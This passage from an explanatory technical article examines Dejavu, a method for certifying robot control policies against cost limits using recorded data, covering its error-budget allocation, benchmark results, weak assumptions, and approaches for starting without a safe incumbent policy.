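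$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which add up to 1 however many tests there are. With the 7.5% budget that Tangri and Calliess use, the levels are:

| Test | Error level | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.75% | 3.75% |
| 2nd | 1.25% | 5% |
| 3rd | 0.625% | 5.625% |
| 4th | 0.375% | 6% |
| 20th | 0.018% | 7.14% |

Later tests need more data, but the increase is modest because the number of episodes required grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha_k$. For a candidate of the same quality, the twentieth test needs roughly 2.6 times as many episodes as the first.

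Dejavu itself uses the budget more efficiently. If it refuses a candidate, the next test can reuse the recorded episodes. If it promotes one, the next test receives that test's error level. The guarantee still holds because the level covers only the risk of promoting an unsafe candidate. Promoting a safe candidate involves no such error, and once an unsafe one is promoted the guarantee has already failed, so later mistakes don't increase the probability of failure.

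Dejavu also reserves part of each share for tests that follow a refusal, so the first test has a level of 1.875% instead of 3.75%. It fixes all the levels for one incumbent before collecting that incumbent's data. Otherwise, an engineer could give the largest share to a candidate that already looked lucky in those data.

Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5% for the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe. The full guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, no policy Dejavu ever deploys has an average cost above the limit.

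### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on two robot tasks from *CRAX* and a small grid called IcyLake, with 20 seeds for each. A second simulator with less favourable physics served as the real environment. "Retained weight" in the table is the average weight left after capping, which is 1 if the cap never applies.

| | Half-cheetah with a speed limit | Point robot reaching goals | IcyLake |
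|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main differences from training | Stronger motors, less mass and damping | Stronger motors, less damping, a one-step delay | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| "Real" steps available | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Average steps used | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Retained weight | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

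Dejavu reportedly met its lifetime guarantee in all three environments. The guarantee allows a 10% chance of promoting an unsafe policy in each run, or an average of two runs in 20, so meeting it doesn't mean that no unsafe policy was promoted. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the 10% figure. Even if none of them promoted an unsafe policy, the true rate could be as high as 14%.

Among the methods that stayed safe, Dejavu earned the most reward. CPO, which trained directly in the "real" environment, earned more but often used policies that exceeded the limit. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), an older method, also tests candidate policies on recorded data, but its policies hardly improved.

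SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty weight separately for each environment, using trial runs in the "real" version. The recommended starting weight was 7 for the half-cheetah and 120 for IcyLake, but the best weights were 0.1 and 5. At 120, no policy could meet the penalised limit on IcyLake even in simulation, so training would only have reduced cost. The comparison counts SPiDR as using no real data, but this leaves out the trial runs used for tuning.

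Dejavu needs a lot of data. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would have to run continuously for about five and a half days to collect 9.57 million steps. This is acceptable for a fleet already at work, since the incumbent policy would be running anyway, but less practical for one experimental robot.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The retained weights show that the cap applied in all three environments, so the guarantee's assumption failed in each. The half-cheetah is the most worrying case. If cost were unrelated to the weights, the test would detect about 80% of the candidate's true cost, and a policy with a cost of just under 6.25 could eventually pass a limit of 5. The error could be larger if the costly episodes have the large weights. The good safety record on this task is therefore experimental evidence for Dejavu and does not follow from the proof. An engineer should check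 the retained weight before trusting a promotion.

The incumbent has to be safe and act partly at random. If it never takes an action that the candidate might take, the ratio has a zero in the denominator, and engineers can't estimate that action's consequences from the recorded data. Many ordinary controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way, so an engineer would have to add some randomness and then check that the controller was still safe.

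Finding the first incumbent may also depend on knowing how wrong the simulator is. For the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the initial policy in simulation under a much stricter cost limit, which they chose by testing policies under the worst conditions in the "real" range. Once the initial policy is trained, Dejavu's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the simulator, but someone starting with a real robot may not know the worst conditions it will face.

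Costs are easy to bound when each unsafe step has a cost of 1, but harder when they measure money or physical damage, because the engineer needs a firm maximum. A high maximum makes the test slower, even if costs that high hardly ever occur.

The engineer also must not use the incumbent's data, or the results of tests on it, to train or choose the next candidate. This rules out some natural steps, such as using the latest recordings to correct the simulator or making the next candidate more cautious because the last one narrowly failed. Once Dejavu promotes a candidate and starts collecting new data, the engineer can use the old recordings freely.

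Tangri and Calliess also acknowledge that the method assumes independent episodes in an environment that doesn't change. Real machines wear out, and many run continuously without being reset.

Finally, the certified cost is discounted, so violations late in an episode add little to it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that spent the last 500 of 1,000 steps in a hazard would add less than 0.7 to its cost. The limit on the goal task is 8, so a policy could pass the test and still spend half of each episode in a hazard. If late violations matter, the engineer should use a discount factor much closer to 1, but this raises the largest possible $X$, so the test needs more data.

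### Starting without a safe incumbent

Sometimes no suitable policy is running yet. A parked robot may be safe, but it never takes the actions the engineer wants to evaluate. A human operator may safely take useful actions, but nobody knows how likely the operator was to choose each one, so Dejavu's weights can't be calculated directly.

One option is to train a very cautious policy, for example with SPiDR and a high penalty weight, and run it under supervision. If its measured cost is low enough over enough episodes, it can become the first incumbent. Dejavu can then test less cautious candidates against the incumbent's data. The first supervised run is still risky, but less so than running an ordinary policy.

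In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train a good policy for each of many simulated versions of the task, plus one safe policy that meets the cost limit, with some margin, in all of them. In the real environment, the agent begins with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others, choosing one policy at the start of each episode. Mixing limits the average cost. For example, if the safe policy has an average cost of 10 and a new one can't exceed 100, using the new policy in one episode out of six keeps the average at or below 25.

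A proof shows that, with high probability, every mixture the agent uses while learning stays within the limit. It assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones and that a single policy can be safe in all of them. Adding more varied simulators makes the first assumption more plausible but the second harder to satisfy. The experiments so far cover only a grid world.

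If no policy is safe across all the plausible versions, the first run needs safeguards outside the policy. The engineer can lower the robot's speed, replace people with dummies or fence off the area. An engineer with an accurate model of the machine can also use a backup controller like Yun and colleagues'.
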